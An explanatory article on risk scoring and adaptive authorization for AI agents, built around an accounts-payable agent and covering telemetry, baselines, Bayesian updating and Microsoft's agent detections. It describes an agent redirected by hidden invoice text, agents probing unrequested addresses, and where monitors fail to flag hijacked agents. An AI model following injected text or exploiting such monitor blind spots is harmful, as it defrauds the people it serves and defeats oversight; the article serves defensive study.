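# Risk scoring of AI agents that feeds back into authorization and credentials

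## What the loop is and why a valid credential is not enough

In risk-adaptive access control for AI agents, a system monitors what an agent does, continually estimates how dangerous it is, and changes its permissions as the estimate changes. An *agent* here is software built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, for a person or on its own. The estimate, called a *risk score*, is the likelihood that someone has compromised the agent or that the agent is about to cause harm. When the score rises, the system can narrow what the agent may do, require stronger proof or a person's approval, or revoke the agent's credential. A *credential* is anything an agent presents to prove who it is or what it may do, such as a key, a certificate or a token. *Revocation* makes a credential stop working before it expires.

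Older designs do most of their checking at the start of a session, when software proves its identity and receives permissions that it keeps until the session ends. This works well enough for a program that does the same thing every day. But an agent decides what to do as it goes, based partly on what it has just read, so its behaviour can go wrong while its credential is still valid.

### One payment from start to finish

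Suppose a company runs an agent in its accounts-payable department. The agent reads invoices, looks up suppliers in the company's register and requests payments. One morning it reads a $4,200 invoice from a stationery firm the company has used for years.

First the agent *authenticates*, or proves its identity, by signing a message with its private key. The company's identity server checks the signature with the matching public key and issues an *access token*, a short-lived credential that lets its holder use named resources within a stated *scope*. This token lasts an hour, and its scope covers reading invoices and supplier records and requesting payments of up to $10,000 each. The agent matches the invoice to the supplier's record and calls the payment service with the token attached.

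A gateway in front of the payment service intercepts the call. The gateway is the *policy enforcement point*, the component that carries out the decision to allow or block a request. It passes the details to the *policy decision point*, which decides whether to allow the request. The decision point verifies the token's signature and expiry time, confirms that the scope includes payments, checks that $4,200 is within the limit and returns "allow". The gateway then lets the call through, and the stationery firm receives the payment.

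*Authorization* is that second decision, about whether a given identity may take a given action on a given resource. If the agent had asked for $12,000 with the same token, its identity would still have been genuine, but the gateway would have refused the request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, recommends making this decision anew at every tool call, because the call is when a model's plan takes effect in the world.

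Authorization also depends on whose authority the agent is using. When the agent clears the invoice queue overnight without a user's request, it acts under its own identity, with permissions the company has granted to the agent itself. If a clerk asks it to pay one invoice, it acts with the clerk's authority, and a well-made token names both of them. The sequence of people and agents through which authority passes is the *delegation chain*. In a sound chain, authority never increases from one step to the next, so a clerk who may approve $5,000 cannot authorize the agent to approve $10,000. If a system doesn't enforce this, a clerk with no payment rights can get an invoice paid by asking an agent that has them. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

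When something goes wrong, suspending the agent's own identity halts the whole overnight queue, whereas cancelling a token tied to one clerk's task can leave everyone else's work running. If the agent borrows the clerk's login, nobody can tell from the logs which of them acted, so the agent's odd behaviour is recorded against the clerk.

### Three bad payments with a good token

The simplest failure is theft. Someone copies the token from a poorly protected log file and requests $9,500 for an account they control. Unless the system ties the token to a particular machine or key, the request reaches the decision point with a genuine signature, a live token and an amount under the limit. Forgery can have much the same result. Executive Gov's *CISA, NIST Release Draft Report on Identity Token Cyberthreats for Public Comment* recounts that attackers in the 2020 SolarWinds compromise got past multi-factor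 authentication by forging the signed statements that one system uses to confirm a user's identity to another. NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted guidance for federal agencies and cloud providers on protecting tokens from forgery, theft and misuse.

In the second case, an invoice contains a line of white text on a white background with an instruction to use new bank details for the stationery firm. The agent follows the instruction and sends the $4,200 to a stranger. In this attack, called *prompt injection*, instructions hidden in material an agent reads divert it from its task. The request still came from the right agent, on the right machine, with its own token. Surapani and colleagues class the attack as an authorization bypass because text from an untrusted document is acted on with the authority of the person who set the task.

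The third case has no attacker. The payment service times out, the agent assumes the request failed, and it pays the invoice again. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tested agents on another ordinary error, a "not found" response from a web page the user had named. Without any defence, the agents acted unsafely in 83.3 percent of runs, for example by probing addresses nobody had asked for.

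Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, give the common pattern a name: the *trust–authorization mismatch*. The permissions stay fixed while the agent's trustworthiness goes up and down with what it reads and plans. They split an agent's work into three stages. In the first it forms beliefs from its inputs, in the second it forms an intention, and in the third the system grants or refuses permission. Their proposed rule lets an action proceed only if trust outweighs risk by a margin:

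$$\frac{T_B \times T_I}{R_P} \ge \theta$$

$T_B$ is trust in the agent's beliefs, which falls when they rest on unverified sources. $T_I$ is trust in the plan, including the tools it relies on. $R_P$ is the risk of the action, set by the worst of three factors: how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how far the damage could spread. The system runs the action if the overall score is above a high threshold, asks the user if it is between the high threshold and a low one, and refuses if it is below the low one.

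Shi and colleagues work through two cases. In the first, a web advertisement contains text, invisible to a person, that orders a money transfer. They give the belief a trust of 0.09 because it came from an unverified page. They give the intention a trust of 0.3 and the transfer a risk of 1.0. The ratio is 0.027, far below their threshold of 1.5. The second case is a reported incident from December 2025 involving an agent built into the Doubao AI Phone. Owners asked the agent to grab tickets in flash sales, and it tapped the screen so fast that WeChat and Alipay took it for a bot and froze the owners' accounts. The ratio in this case is 0.2, against a threshold of 1.2.

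The diagnosis is convincing, but the arithmetic is much less so. Shi and colleagues chose the trust values by hand. Worse, if trust cannot exceed 1, as the examples suggest, a transfer with a risk of 1.0 can never score above 1, so the threshold of 1.5 would block even a transfer the owner ordered. The phone example has the same problem, because perfect trust gives a score of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, which is below the threshold of 1.2. So neither example shows that the rule can distinguish a good action from a bad one.

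They also argue from Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, that no procedure can decide for every possible agent whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. This is a real limit on certifying agents in advance, but it has little bearing on a gateway, which can refuse a $12,000 payment without predicting what the agent will do next.

### Closing the loop

Shi and colleagues, among others, point towards a remedy in which the agent's behaviour feeds back into its permissions. In the doctored invoice example, this works as follows.

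1. Observe. The system records that the agent read an invoice and then requested a payment to an account that does not match the supplier register. The recorded stream of such events is the agent's *telemetry*.
2. Score. A payment to an unknown account is rare in this agent's history and common in invoice fraud, so the risk score goes up.
3. Decide. The policy decision point weighs the new score against what is at stake, here $4,200 that would be hard to get back.
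4. Demand proof or restrict. The gateway holds the payment until a clerk has phoned the supplier on a number already on file. A demand of this kind is a *step-up*. The system could also cut the agent's limit to $500, or revoke the token.
5. Observe again. The clerk's answer and the agent's next actions become new evidence, and the score moves once more.

The loop is *closed* because the decision changes what the system observes next. A tool that sends an analyst a list of odd payments every Friday, while the agent's token keeps working, doesn't close the loop. It observes and scores, but its findings don't change what the agent can do.

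Restricting an agent also changes the behavior used to score it. After the limit drops to $500, the absence of larger payments is not evidence that the agent has recovered, because it can no longer make them. A blocked agent may also retry several times or look for another way to finish its task, which can look like an attack. If the system ignores the effects of its own restrictions, it will score the agent's risk too low in the first case and too high in the second.

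### Older attempts to price access

Using risk to decide access predates AI agents. Risk-based sign-in requires more proof when the circumstances of a login seem unusual, as when a bank asks for an extra code after a sign-in from abroad. NIST's glossary entry *Risk Adaptive (Adaptable) Access Control* applies the idea to access in general. Under its definition, access depends on the user's identity, the mission need and the current security risk, which is judged by factors such as the strength of the sign-in method and the user's location.

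The push to quantify that risk came out of the American secrecy system. In 2004 JASON, a scientific panel that advises the US government, told the Department of Defense that its rules for classified information were too rigid and that people were working around them. According to Secrecy News's *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), some military users left drone imagery from Iraq unclassified and protected it with improvised procedures. JASON called minimizing risk "the wrong metric" and proposed that the government first decide how many secret documents a year it could tolerate losing, then share information up to that level.

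*Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007), a paper from IBM and the Department of Defense, turned the idea into a working model. It defines quantified risk as the probability of damage multiplied by the value of that damage. The system allows an access if its risk is below a soft boundary and denies it if the risk is above a hard boundary. In between, the system allows the access with precautions such as extra auditing. Each user also has a line of risk credit, and for each access in this middle band the system deducts the risk in excess of the soft boundary.

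In the accounts-payable case, suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the $4,200 payment is bad and that the company would lose all of it. The quantified risk is 0.02 × $4,200 = $84. With a soft boundary at $50 and a hard one at $500, the payment goes ahead under extra auditing and uses up $34 of credit. (The risk score in the loop corresponds to the 2 percent. The money at stake comes in at the decision.)

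Cheng and colleagues admit that nobody can know the 2 percent figure accurately. They suggest ranking accesses by how likely misuse seems, then assigning probabilities that rise with the rank and correcting them with experience. They argue that every access policy is a guess about future conduct, and that theirs at least makes the guess explicit. They also point out that a security clearance does not guarantee how its holder will behave, and that most leaks of classified information come from people with high clearances. The accounts-payable example raises the same problem with an agent in place of a human employee.

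### Why people did without it, and whether agents need it

The idea did not catch on for controlling what people may do once they are inside a system. Du and colleagues think that ordinary permissions, attached to a job role or set by a file's owner, perhaps gave a good enough balance for human users. *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences*, a paper on one way of computing the risk, also warns that a malicious user may do damage before any precaution takes effect, and that the computation may be too slow at scale. Secrecy News noted at the time that JASON did not analyse the obstacles to adoption.

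Du and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Perplexity, argue that it is riskier to give broad permissions to agents than to people. Employees usually have permissions broad enough to let them do serious harm. Organisations can tolerate this because most employees mean well, audits and the threat of being sacked deter most of the others, and a person can only do so much in an hour. An agent works at machine speed, has no job to lose, and may take steps that the rules permit but hardly any employee would think of.

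Agents also carry out long sequences of actions, so checking each action separately can miss their combined effect. Thirty payments of $9,900 each stay under a $10,000 per-payment limit but total $297,000. Surapani and colleagues list limits on such totals among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

Because agents act quickly and in long sequences, it makes sense to track their cumulative risk. But I think the lack of deterrence also weakens the case for incentives. In 2007, Cheng and colleagues proposed rewarding employees who spent their risk credit well, and an agent can't be motivated by a bonus. A risk budget can still cap the total risk an agent takes, though it won't teach the agent to be careful.

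A simpler alternative is *least privilege*, which means giving the agent only the permissions its task requires and fixing them in advance. The accounts-payable agent could be limited to paying accounts already in the supplier register, up to a fixed daily total, and never paying the same invoice twice. Those three rules would stop the doctored invoice and the duplicate payment, and would leave a thief with little to gain. They require no history of the agent's behaviour, an auditor can read them, and they don't raise an alarm merely because the agent behaves unusually one day.

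Some of the best evidence for fixed rules comes from Du and colleagues' tests of a risk-based system. On AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks with planted injections, attacks succeeded 53.7 percent of the time against an undefended agent. Limits drawn from the user's request, such as a named recipient or a maximum number of emails, reduced that to 9.1 percent on their own. Adding the rest of the system, including thresholds learned from past behaviour, reduced it to 1.4 percent. However, these limits were tailored to each task, which the permissions of a standing job role are not.

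Fixed rules block legitimate work when they are too tight. One defence in the same study, which removes tools the task does not seem to need, let no attack through on AgentDyn, but the agent under attack completed none of its tasks. The accounts-payable agent would have a milder version of this problem the first time a real supplier changed banks, because a rule that only registered accounts may receive money would block the payment. If the rule is loosened so that the agent can update the register, the white text on the invoice works again.

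## What is observed about an agent and how it becomes evidence

As the accounts-payable agent works, the identity server logs its sign-ins, the gateway logs its payment requests, and the agent's own software may log what it plans to do next. These records become evidence only when a system compares them with what the agent normally does, or with a rule about what it should do. For example, a payment request at 3 a.m. is ordinary for an agent that clears its queue overnight but alarming for one that works only when a clerk asks.

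A record's value also depends on who wrote it, because a hijacked agent may be able to alter a log it writes itself but can't alter one that the identity server keeps.

### Telemetry from the outside in

The outermost records are sign-ins and token requests. The identity server records which agent asked for a token, when, from which address and for what scope. These records can reveal a burst of sign-ins or a request for a system the agent has never used. The agent can't edit them, although it chooses when to request a token. They don't show what the agent does with the token, which it can use for the full hour that it's valid without signing in again.

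A proxy or firewall also records the network destinations an agent connects to. A connection to an unknown server may mean that data is leaking. But emails to a colleague and to a fraudster can go through the same mail service, so the destination alone may reveal little. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions* (2026) says that controls must examine the information exchanged as well as where it goes. The agent can also influence some of the recorded details, since client software typically supplies its own name and version.

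Tool calls are more informative because their arguments show what the agent tried to do, including details such as the supplier, amount and account. The agent chooses the arguments, but it can't hide them afterwards if the gateway keeps the record. The monitoring platform in *BekchiAI* (2026) instead collects events through a small library attached to the agent. The library is easy to install, but an agent that can run code on the same machine might be able to interfere with it.

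Detectors usually condense an agent's tool calls into a few numbers. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) uses ten, including the number of calls, the number of distinct tools, immediate repeats, and how many tool names contain a word such as "send", "delete" or "transfer". These keywords are a simple way to find tools that change something. Of the tools they flagged, 95.7 percent did change something, but they missed 56 percent of the tools that do. These figures are approximate because an AI assistant decided which tools change something. Replacing the keywords with the assistant's labels barely affected how well a simple detector worked.

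The results that tools return are also useful evidence. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), which covers failures rather than attacks, concludes that its detector needs structured tool results and that data on the probability the model assigned to each word it wrote added nothing. This suits a company that rents its model from a provider and can't see inside it. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) also uses only calls and content visible outside the model. It contrasts this approach with MindGuard, which needs the model's attention weights, the internal numbers that govern how much each part of the input influences the output.

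Databases and file servers can record how much data an agent reads. An agent that reads 40,000 supplier records to pay one invoice may be copying the supplier register. It can evade a limit on each request by making many small requests, but a daily total is harder to evade.

Delegation events show one agent starting another, handing it a task or asking a person for help. The identity server can record these events if each agent obtains its own token. If the first agent passes its token on instead, the second agent's calls look like the first one's. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) warn in *Who Governs the Machine?* that systems rarely verify these relationships cryptographically, and that accountability can be lost at every handover.

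The innermost record is the agent's stated plan. *BekchiAI* compares the tools an agent planned to use with the tools it called, and lists any that were unplanned or missing. If the accounts-payable agent planned to pay an invoice and then edited the supplier register, the comparison would list the edit as unplanned. But the agent writes the plan itself, so if it reads the white text on the invoice before planning, the injection can change both the plan and the action, and the two will match.

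### Building a baseline

A *baseline* is a description of an agent's normal behaviour that a system compares with new behaviour. The system can build one from the agent's own history, the behaviour of all agents of the same type, or all runs of the same kind of task.

A baseline built from an agent's own history detects the smallest changes, but a new agent has no history. A baseline for all accounts-payable agents is available from the first day, but it will make an agent look suspicious if its office is the only one that pays suppliers in monthly batches. Separate baselines for each task keep a year-end audit from being mistaken for unusual invoice clearing. However, each task baseline has less data behind it, and the system has to know which task the agent is doing, often by relying on what the agent declares.

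Many agents are too new to have much history. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organizations had registered more than 50 million agents in its management platform, Agent 365, since the platform launched in May.

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, describe a research design from Barclays and Columbia University that builds a separate baseline for each goal an agent pursues. It counts how often each type of event, tool and sequence occurs, then compares recent behaviour with those counts. One of its measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

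$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac12\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i},\qquad m_i=\frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

Here $p_i$ is tool $i$'s share of calls in the baseline and $q_i$ is its share in the recent period. With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no tool in common.

Suppose the accounts-payable agent normally makes one call to read each invoice, one to look up the supplier and one to request payment, so each tool gets a third of the calls. If the agent also starts editing the supplier register for every invoice, each of the four tools gets a quarter, and the divergence is 0.138. If it edits the register only once in a hundred invoices, the divergence is 0.0017. If it follows the white text and sends one payment to a stranger's account, the divergence is 0, because it made the same three calls as usual. To detect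 that payment, the system must check the calls' arguments, for example by counting payments to accounts outside the register.

MI9 uses the Mann–Whitney U test for continuous quantities such as response times, to check whether recent values tend to be higher or lower than earlier ones.

A baseline takes longer to build when it must cover rarer events. As a rule of thumb, if something has not happened in $n$ independent trials, one can be about 95 percent confident that its rate is below $3/n$. For 300 invoices without a payment to a new account, that bound is 1 percent, and an agent handling 60 invoices a day reaches it in five working days. But if suppliers legitimately change banks once in every 500 invoices on average, there is a 55 percent chance that the 300 invoices include no such change. In that case, the first legitimate change would look like abnormal behavior by the agent.

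Wang and colleagues suggest three ways to manage this early period. The system can borrow a baseline from agents with similar goals, set cautious thresholds and refine them as data comes in, or fall back on general anomaly detection.

### When the model, prompt or tools change

A baseline describes one combination of model, prompt and tools. If the company upgrades the model, the new one might look up every supplier twice or process invoices in a different order, and the monitor may report a change in behaviour that the upgrade caused.

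Detectors can have trouble with tools added after training. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide* assigns a number to each tool in its training data and the same "unknown" marker to every other tool. If an update adds a currency converter and a tool for changing bank details, that part of the detector can't tell them apart.

When an agent declares a new goal, MI9 adopts a new baseline only if the agent's behaviour and outside context fit the declaration. This helps when the task changes, but not when the model is upgraded. After an upgrade, the agent's behaviour shifts while its goal stays the same, and MI9 treats that pattern as suspicious.

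A company could keep a separate baseline for each version of an agent and, before releasing a new version, run it on old invoices with payments disabled. Letting the old baseline adjust automatically is easier, but if an attacker hijacks the agent in the week of the upgrade, the baseline will adjust to the hijacked behaviour too.

### Microsoft's six detections

Microsoft Entra ID Protection for agents, part of Microsoft's identity service, is a commercial system of this kind. It builds a baseline of an agent's normal activity and monitors for departures from it. Microsoft does not state how long it takes to learn the baseline. The documentation lists six detections, shown here with harmless events that might trigger them.

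| Detection | What sets it off | A possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent targets a resource it doesn't usually use | It opens the archive for its first annual audit |
| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual | Invoices pile up at the end of the quarter |
| Failed access attempt | The agent tries and fails to reach a resource it isn't authorized to use | Someone changed a folder's permissions by mistake |
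| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signs in for a user whom the system considers risky | The clerk logged in from a hotel abroad |
| Confirmed compromised | An administrator marks the agent as compromised | The administrator is wrong |
| Microsoft Entra threat intelligence | Activity matches attack patterns known to Microsoft | The security team is running an approved test |

The fifth is a human verdict fed back into the system as a detection. The other five come from observing the agent.

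In May 2026 Microsoft classed all six detections as *offline*, meaning it computes them after the event. Offline detections can take up to 48 hours to appear in reports, according to Microsoft's general guide to identity risk. Microsoft's log format for agents also allows for real-time and near-real-time detections. Microsoft's *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents* describes risk as assessed every time an agent acquires a token. This is consistent with offline detection because Conditional Access, Microsoft's policy engine, can check the risk level at every token request even if that level doesn't yet reflect the agent's latest actions.

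These detections would probably miss most of the bad payments in the running example. An agent that follows the white text or pays an invoice twice still signs in at its usual rate and uses its usual payment service. A thief with a copied token doesn't need to sign in, and would stand out only by trying something the agent doesn't normally do.

The risk levels have the same emphasis. Microsoft's general guide, written mainly about user accounts, defines low, medium and high risk by how confident the company is that an unauthorized party knows the account's credentials. High means great confidence that the account is compromised. Medium means one or more moderately serious anomalies with less confidence, and low means weaker signs still. This definition suits credential theft, but it fits prompt injection badly because the attacker never learns the credential, and it doesn't fit the duplicate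 payment at all. The levels also don't measure how much money is at stake.

An administrator who investigates a flagged agent can respond in several ways, with different effects on later scoring:

- "Confirm compromise" sets the agent's risk to high and adds a new detection to its record. Any policy that blocks high-risk agents then applies.
- "Confirm safe" sets the risk to none and tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity. It is for false positives.
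- "Dismiss" clears the current risk, but the system keeps flagging similar activity. It is for risk that no longer matters, or for what Microsoft calls a benign true positive. In its guidance on sign-ins, Microsoft gives a known penetration test as an example.

Suppose the agent opens the invoice archive for an audit and sets off the first detection. If the administrator chooses "dismiss", the same alarm may return next year. If she chooses "confirm safe", next year's audit shouldn't set off the alarm, but a thief who uses the agent to copy the archive may not set it off either. Microsoft doesn't define "similar" in its guidance for agents, so she can't know how much she is exempting. She also mostly reviews activity that the system has flagged, so her feedback can help reduce false alarms but provides little information about the attacks the system missed.

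Microsoft (2026) describes Insider Risk Management as scoring agents on their responses, the data they access and what they share, using baselines and indicators set by policy. In October 2026, the company announced Dynamic Agent Risk. Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu* describes it as combining identity, network and data signals with tool calls. It is also meant to judge whether an agent's actions still match what the user intended.

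### Putting goals into the record

MI9 is based on the view that most violations begin with events that ordinary monitoring misses, such as an agent revising its goal or retrieving a memory. Its telemetry therefore covers three categories of events. *Cognitive events* include setting a goal and starting a plan, *action events* include calling a tool, and *coordination events* include starting a subagent or asking a person for help. Because the record includes the agent's history and current goal, the system can evaluate whether an agent that moved from data analysis to system configuration should keep its access to a database.

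The system can also check the order of events. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, it reports a violation unless a manager approves a bank transfer within 60 seconds of the agent's request. If the manager approves in time but the record of the approval takes two minutes to arrive, the system will report a violation that never happened. This seems to contradict their claim that late records may cause such checks to miss a violation but never to report a false one.

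In tests on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, MI9 detected 99.81 percent of violations. Two existing tools used together, OpenTelemetry for monitoring and Open Policy Agent for rules, detected 93.98 percent without the cognitive events. The differences in timing were larger. MI9 gave an early signal for 67 percent of violations, compared with 34 percent for the existing tools, and blocked 58 percent of attempts, compared with 12 percent.

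These results are weak evidence about real agents. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios and the logs, and a Gemini model judged the outcome. The generated logs followed MI9's own categories, so every cognitive event was available to record. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, some agent software exposes mainly actions, and that agents built on opaque services may not expose the steps MI9 is designed to monitor.

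The reported false positive rate of 0.0121 percent is the number of false alarms divided by the number of detections, or about one false alarm in 8,300 detections. The usual definition divides by the number of harmless cases instead. A company needs the usual rate to estimate how often the system would interrupt legitimate work, and scenarios written around violations are poorly suited to measuring it.

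### Whose behaviour was it?

A baseline is useful only if the system attaches each event to the right identity. *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a post by Graeber for the security company Red Canary, shows how hard this can be when an agent works on a user's behalf. In his staged example, an agent uses Graeber's account to email an outsider with the subject "Here is your invoice".

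Graeber needed three logs to reconstruct what happened. The mail log contained identifiers for both him and the agent, but its network address belonged to Microsoft. The log of the API that sent the email had the true address. The sign-in log had the agent's name and the scope of its token. Microsoft filed that sign-in with user sign-ins, and no field explicitly recorded that the agent was acting for a person. Graeber inferred this from a combination of two other fields, a pattern he had learned by reproducing each type of sign-in.

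A monitor that groups events by user would add this email to Graeber's history. This attributes the agent's actions to the user and, over time, distorts the baseline for the user's normal behavior. If an agent reads 400 invoices every night under a clerk's login, that activity becomes part of the clerk's baseline, and a thief with the clerk's password can do the same without looking unusual. Separate agent identities prevent this if every log records both the agent and the person it is working for.

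Risk can also pass from the person to the agent. Under Microsoft's fourth detection, a clerk's suspicious login counts against an agent that signs in on her behalf. This is reasonable if a thief is using her account to direct the agent. But if the agent works for forty clerks and the system keeps one score for all of its work, one clerk's login from a hotel can affect the agent's work for the other thirty-nine.

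### Can behaviour reveal intent?

The sign-in record for Graeber's email listed the risk as "none". The user had consented, and the token allowed the agent to send mail. A genuine invoice would have produced the same calls.

An agent's behaviour is stronger evidence of an attack when the attacker diverts the agent to a different job. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026) gives the example of an expenses agent that attempts an operation unrelated to expenses after a prompt injection. A monitor that is given the agent's task has a good chance of detecting this. It has much less evidence when the attacker has the agent do its normal job with one detail changed.

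Suppose a supplier writes on Monday to say it has changed banks, and on Tuesday a fraudster sends the same letter in another supplier's name. Each time, the agent reads the letter, looks up the supplier and requests a $4,200 payment to an account that isn't in the register. It uses the same tools in the same order and states the same plan, so if the two suppliers have similar histories, any score computed from these records will also be the same.

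Recording where the account number came from helps to separate the two payments from routine ones, but not from each other, because both numbers came from a letter. Knowing the agent's intention would not separate them either, because it intends to pay the supplier on both days. On Tuesday it is wrong about who owns the account.

The records still justify raising the risk score on both days if payments to new accounts are much more common in fraud than in honest work. To distinguish Monday's payment from Tuesday's, someone has to phone the supplier.

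## Turning evidence into a score by Bayesian updating

Records from the gateway and the identity server may justify raising an agent's risk score, but they don't show by how much. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a belief when evidence arrives, gives an exact answer if the probabilities it needs can be supplied.

In these calculations, the risk score is the probability that someone has compromised the agent. A *trust score*, which people often confuse with it, estimates how reliably the agent has behaved. Trust is not one minus risk. An agent that has paid 5,000 invoices correctly deserves a high trust score, but if a thief copied its token this morning, that record doesn't make the next request any safer. Another agent may have a low trust score because it pays one invoice in ten twice, even though nobody has attacked it.

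The same event can also move the two scores by different amounts. A duplicate payment is a failure, so trust should fall. But it is weak evidence of compromise, because a fraudster gains nothing when the stationery firm gets its $4,200 twice.

### Is the agent compromised now?

Let $C$ mean that the agent is compromised, $\bar C$ that it isn't, and $E$ something the system has observed. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possibility after the observation:

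$$P(C\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid C)\,P(C)}{P(E)},\qquad P(\bar C\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid \bar C)\,P(\bar C)}{P(E)}$$

Dividing one equation by the other removes $P(E)$, the overall probability of the observation:

$$\frac{P(C\mid E)}{P(\bar C\mid E)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(\bar C)}\times\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid\bar C)}$$

In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the odds of compromise after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the agent is compromised than if it isn't. A probability $p$ corresponds to odds of $p/(1-p)$, and odds of $o$ convert back to a probability of $o/(1+o)$.

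Suppose the company believes that 0.1 percent of agents like this one are compromised on any given day. This starting belief is the *prior*, and it gives odds of 0.001/0.999, or about 0.001. The accounts-payable agent then opens a folder it has never used. The company estimates that a compromised agent does this on 40 percent of days and a healthy one on 2 percent, so the likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.02 = 20. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio raises them to about 0.02, which is a risk of about 2.0 percent.

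An agent that opens an unfamiliar folder is still unlikely to be compromised, because compromised agents are rare. Out of 100,000 agents, 100 are compromised, and 40 of those open an unfamiliar folder. Of the 99,900 healthy agents, 1,998 also open one, so only about 2% of the agents that do so are compromised.

Later that day the agent reads far more supplier records than usual. The company puts the probability of this at 0.5 for a compromised agent and 0.01 for a healthy one, a ratio of 50. If the two signals are independent, both among compromised agents and among healthy ones, the system can multiply the odds by this ratio too. The odds become 0.001 × 20 × 50 = 1, a risk of about 50 percent.

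Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In base 10, the prior odds are worth −3 points, the unfamiliar folder adds 1.3 and the heavy reading adds 1.7, for a total of 0, which means even odds. A system that adds up points for suspicious events can therefore do exact Bayesian updating, provided the points are logarithms of likelihood ratios rather than arbitrary numbers.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs. With a prior of 0.01 percent, the same two signals give a risk of 9 percent, and with a prior of 1 percent they give 91 percent. The company can measure the 2 percent figure for unfamiliar folders from the agent's baseline. It will struggle to measure the 40 percent figure for compromised agents because few companies have observed many of them, so that figure has to come from staged attacks or someone's judgment. If the true figure is 10 percent, the risk after both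 signals is 20 percent instead of 50 percent.

The 40 percent is also an average over different attacks. A thief with a copied token may well explore unfamiliar folders, but an agent that follows instructions in white text on an invoice has no reason to. For the invoice attack, the likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the signal provides almost no evidence.

A day without unusual activity is also evidence. A compromised agent stays out of unfamiliar folders on 60 percent of days and a healthy one on 98 percent, so a day without such access has a likelihood ratio of 0.61 and lowers the odds of compromise by 39 percent. If a system updates only when something odd happens, its risk scores will drift upwards because it ignores the evidence that would lower them.

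### When two signals share a cause

The 50 percent result assumes that the two signals are independent, but an ordinary event can make them occur together. During an annual audit, for example, a healthy agent has to open the archive for the first time and read thousands of old records, so if it produces one signal, it is likely to produce the other.

If the individual probabilities stay the same but a healthy agent that reads unusually many records also opens an unfamiliar folder 80 percent of the time, the probability that a healthy agent does both is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. This is forty times the 0.0002 that independence implies. If the signals remain independent among compromised agents, the probability that a compromised agent does both is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The correct ratio for the pair is then 0.2/0.008 = 25 instead of 1,000, and the risk is 2.4 percent instead of 50 percent. Even if compromised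 agents show both signals as often as the individual probabilities allow, the risk is only 4.8 percent.

This mistake is easy to make with logs because one event can appear in several of them. The emailed invoice that Graeber traced at Red Canary left records in three logs. A system that treated those records as independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 20, would multiply the odds by 8,000 and put the risk at 89 percent. If the email is counted once, with the same ratio, the evidence justifies a risk of only 2 percent.

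AI monitors can have the same problem. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026), which describes a design for agents that vote on what to admit to a shared knowledge base, warns that agents built on the same language model give correlated judgments. If three monitors running on one model all flag a payment, the company has fewer than three independent opinions, and perhaps little more than one.

A cautious system can group related signals and count only the strongest in each group. In the audit example, that means using only the ratio of 50, which gives 4.8 percent. This is twice the correct figure, but much closer to it than 50 percent. Estimating how often signals occur together is more accurate, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and for most of them the company has hardly any data on compromised agents.

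### Letting the hidden state change

The calculation so far assumes that the agent is either compromised or healthy for the whole period. That assumption may be close enough over a single day, but over a month it produces meaningless results.

Suppose the agent goes 30 days without opening an unfamiliar folder. Multiplying the odds by 0.61 each day lowers the risk from 0.1 percent to about 4 in 10 billion. If the agent opens an unfamiliar folder on day 31, the ratio of 20 raises the risk only to about 1 in 120 million. After 30 quiet days, it is almost impossible for new evidence to trigger an alarm, even if a thief took the token the night before.

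The fix is to let the state change between observations. Let $p_{t-1}$ be the risk after yesterday's evidence, $h$ the daily chance that a healthy agent becomes compromised, and $u$ the daily chance that a compromised agent recovers. Before looking at today's evidence, the system calculates

$$p_t^{-}=p_{t-1}(1-u)+(1-p_{t-1})h$$

and uses the result as today's prior. It then applies Bayes' rule as before. Statisticians call this a hidden Markov model, because the state is never visible and depends only on the state one step earlier.

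With $h$ = 0.1 percent and no recovery, a long run of quiet days no longer drives the risk towards zero. The prior settles at about 0.26 percent each morning, and one unfamiliar folder raises the risk to 4.9 percent. The company can include its own precautions through the recovery rate, $u$. If it replaces the agent's key every night, $u$ should be high for key theft, but not for a malicious instruction stored in the agent's memory, which a new key does not remove.

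Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a much larger model of this kind for monitoring AI systems in general. It replaces the two states with four sets of continuous hidden variables. One set changes quickly and follows the current exchange between the AI system and its surroundings. The others change slowly and represent risk from the training data, the hardware and the model. Each has a Gaussian distribution, whose mean is the best estimate and whose spread represents the uncertainty.

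At each step, CENTRY compares its prediction of the AI system's behaviour with what the system did, infers which hidden states could explain the behaviour, and converts those that change slowly into risk ratings between 0 and 1. It then chooses an intervention, such as turning off code execution or requiring human approval. It passes the current estimate through a model of how the hidden states change to get the prior for the next step.

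That model takes the latest intervention as an input, so a system built this way can account for the effects of its own restrictions, such as the $500 payment limit. The system has to learn what each intervention does.

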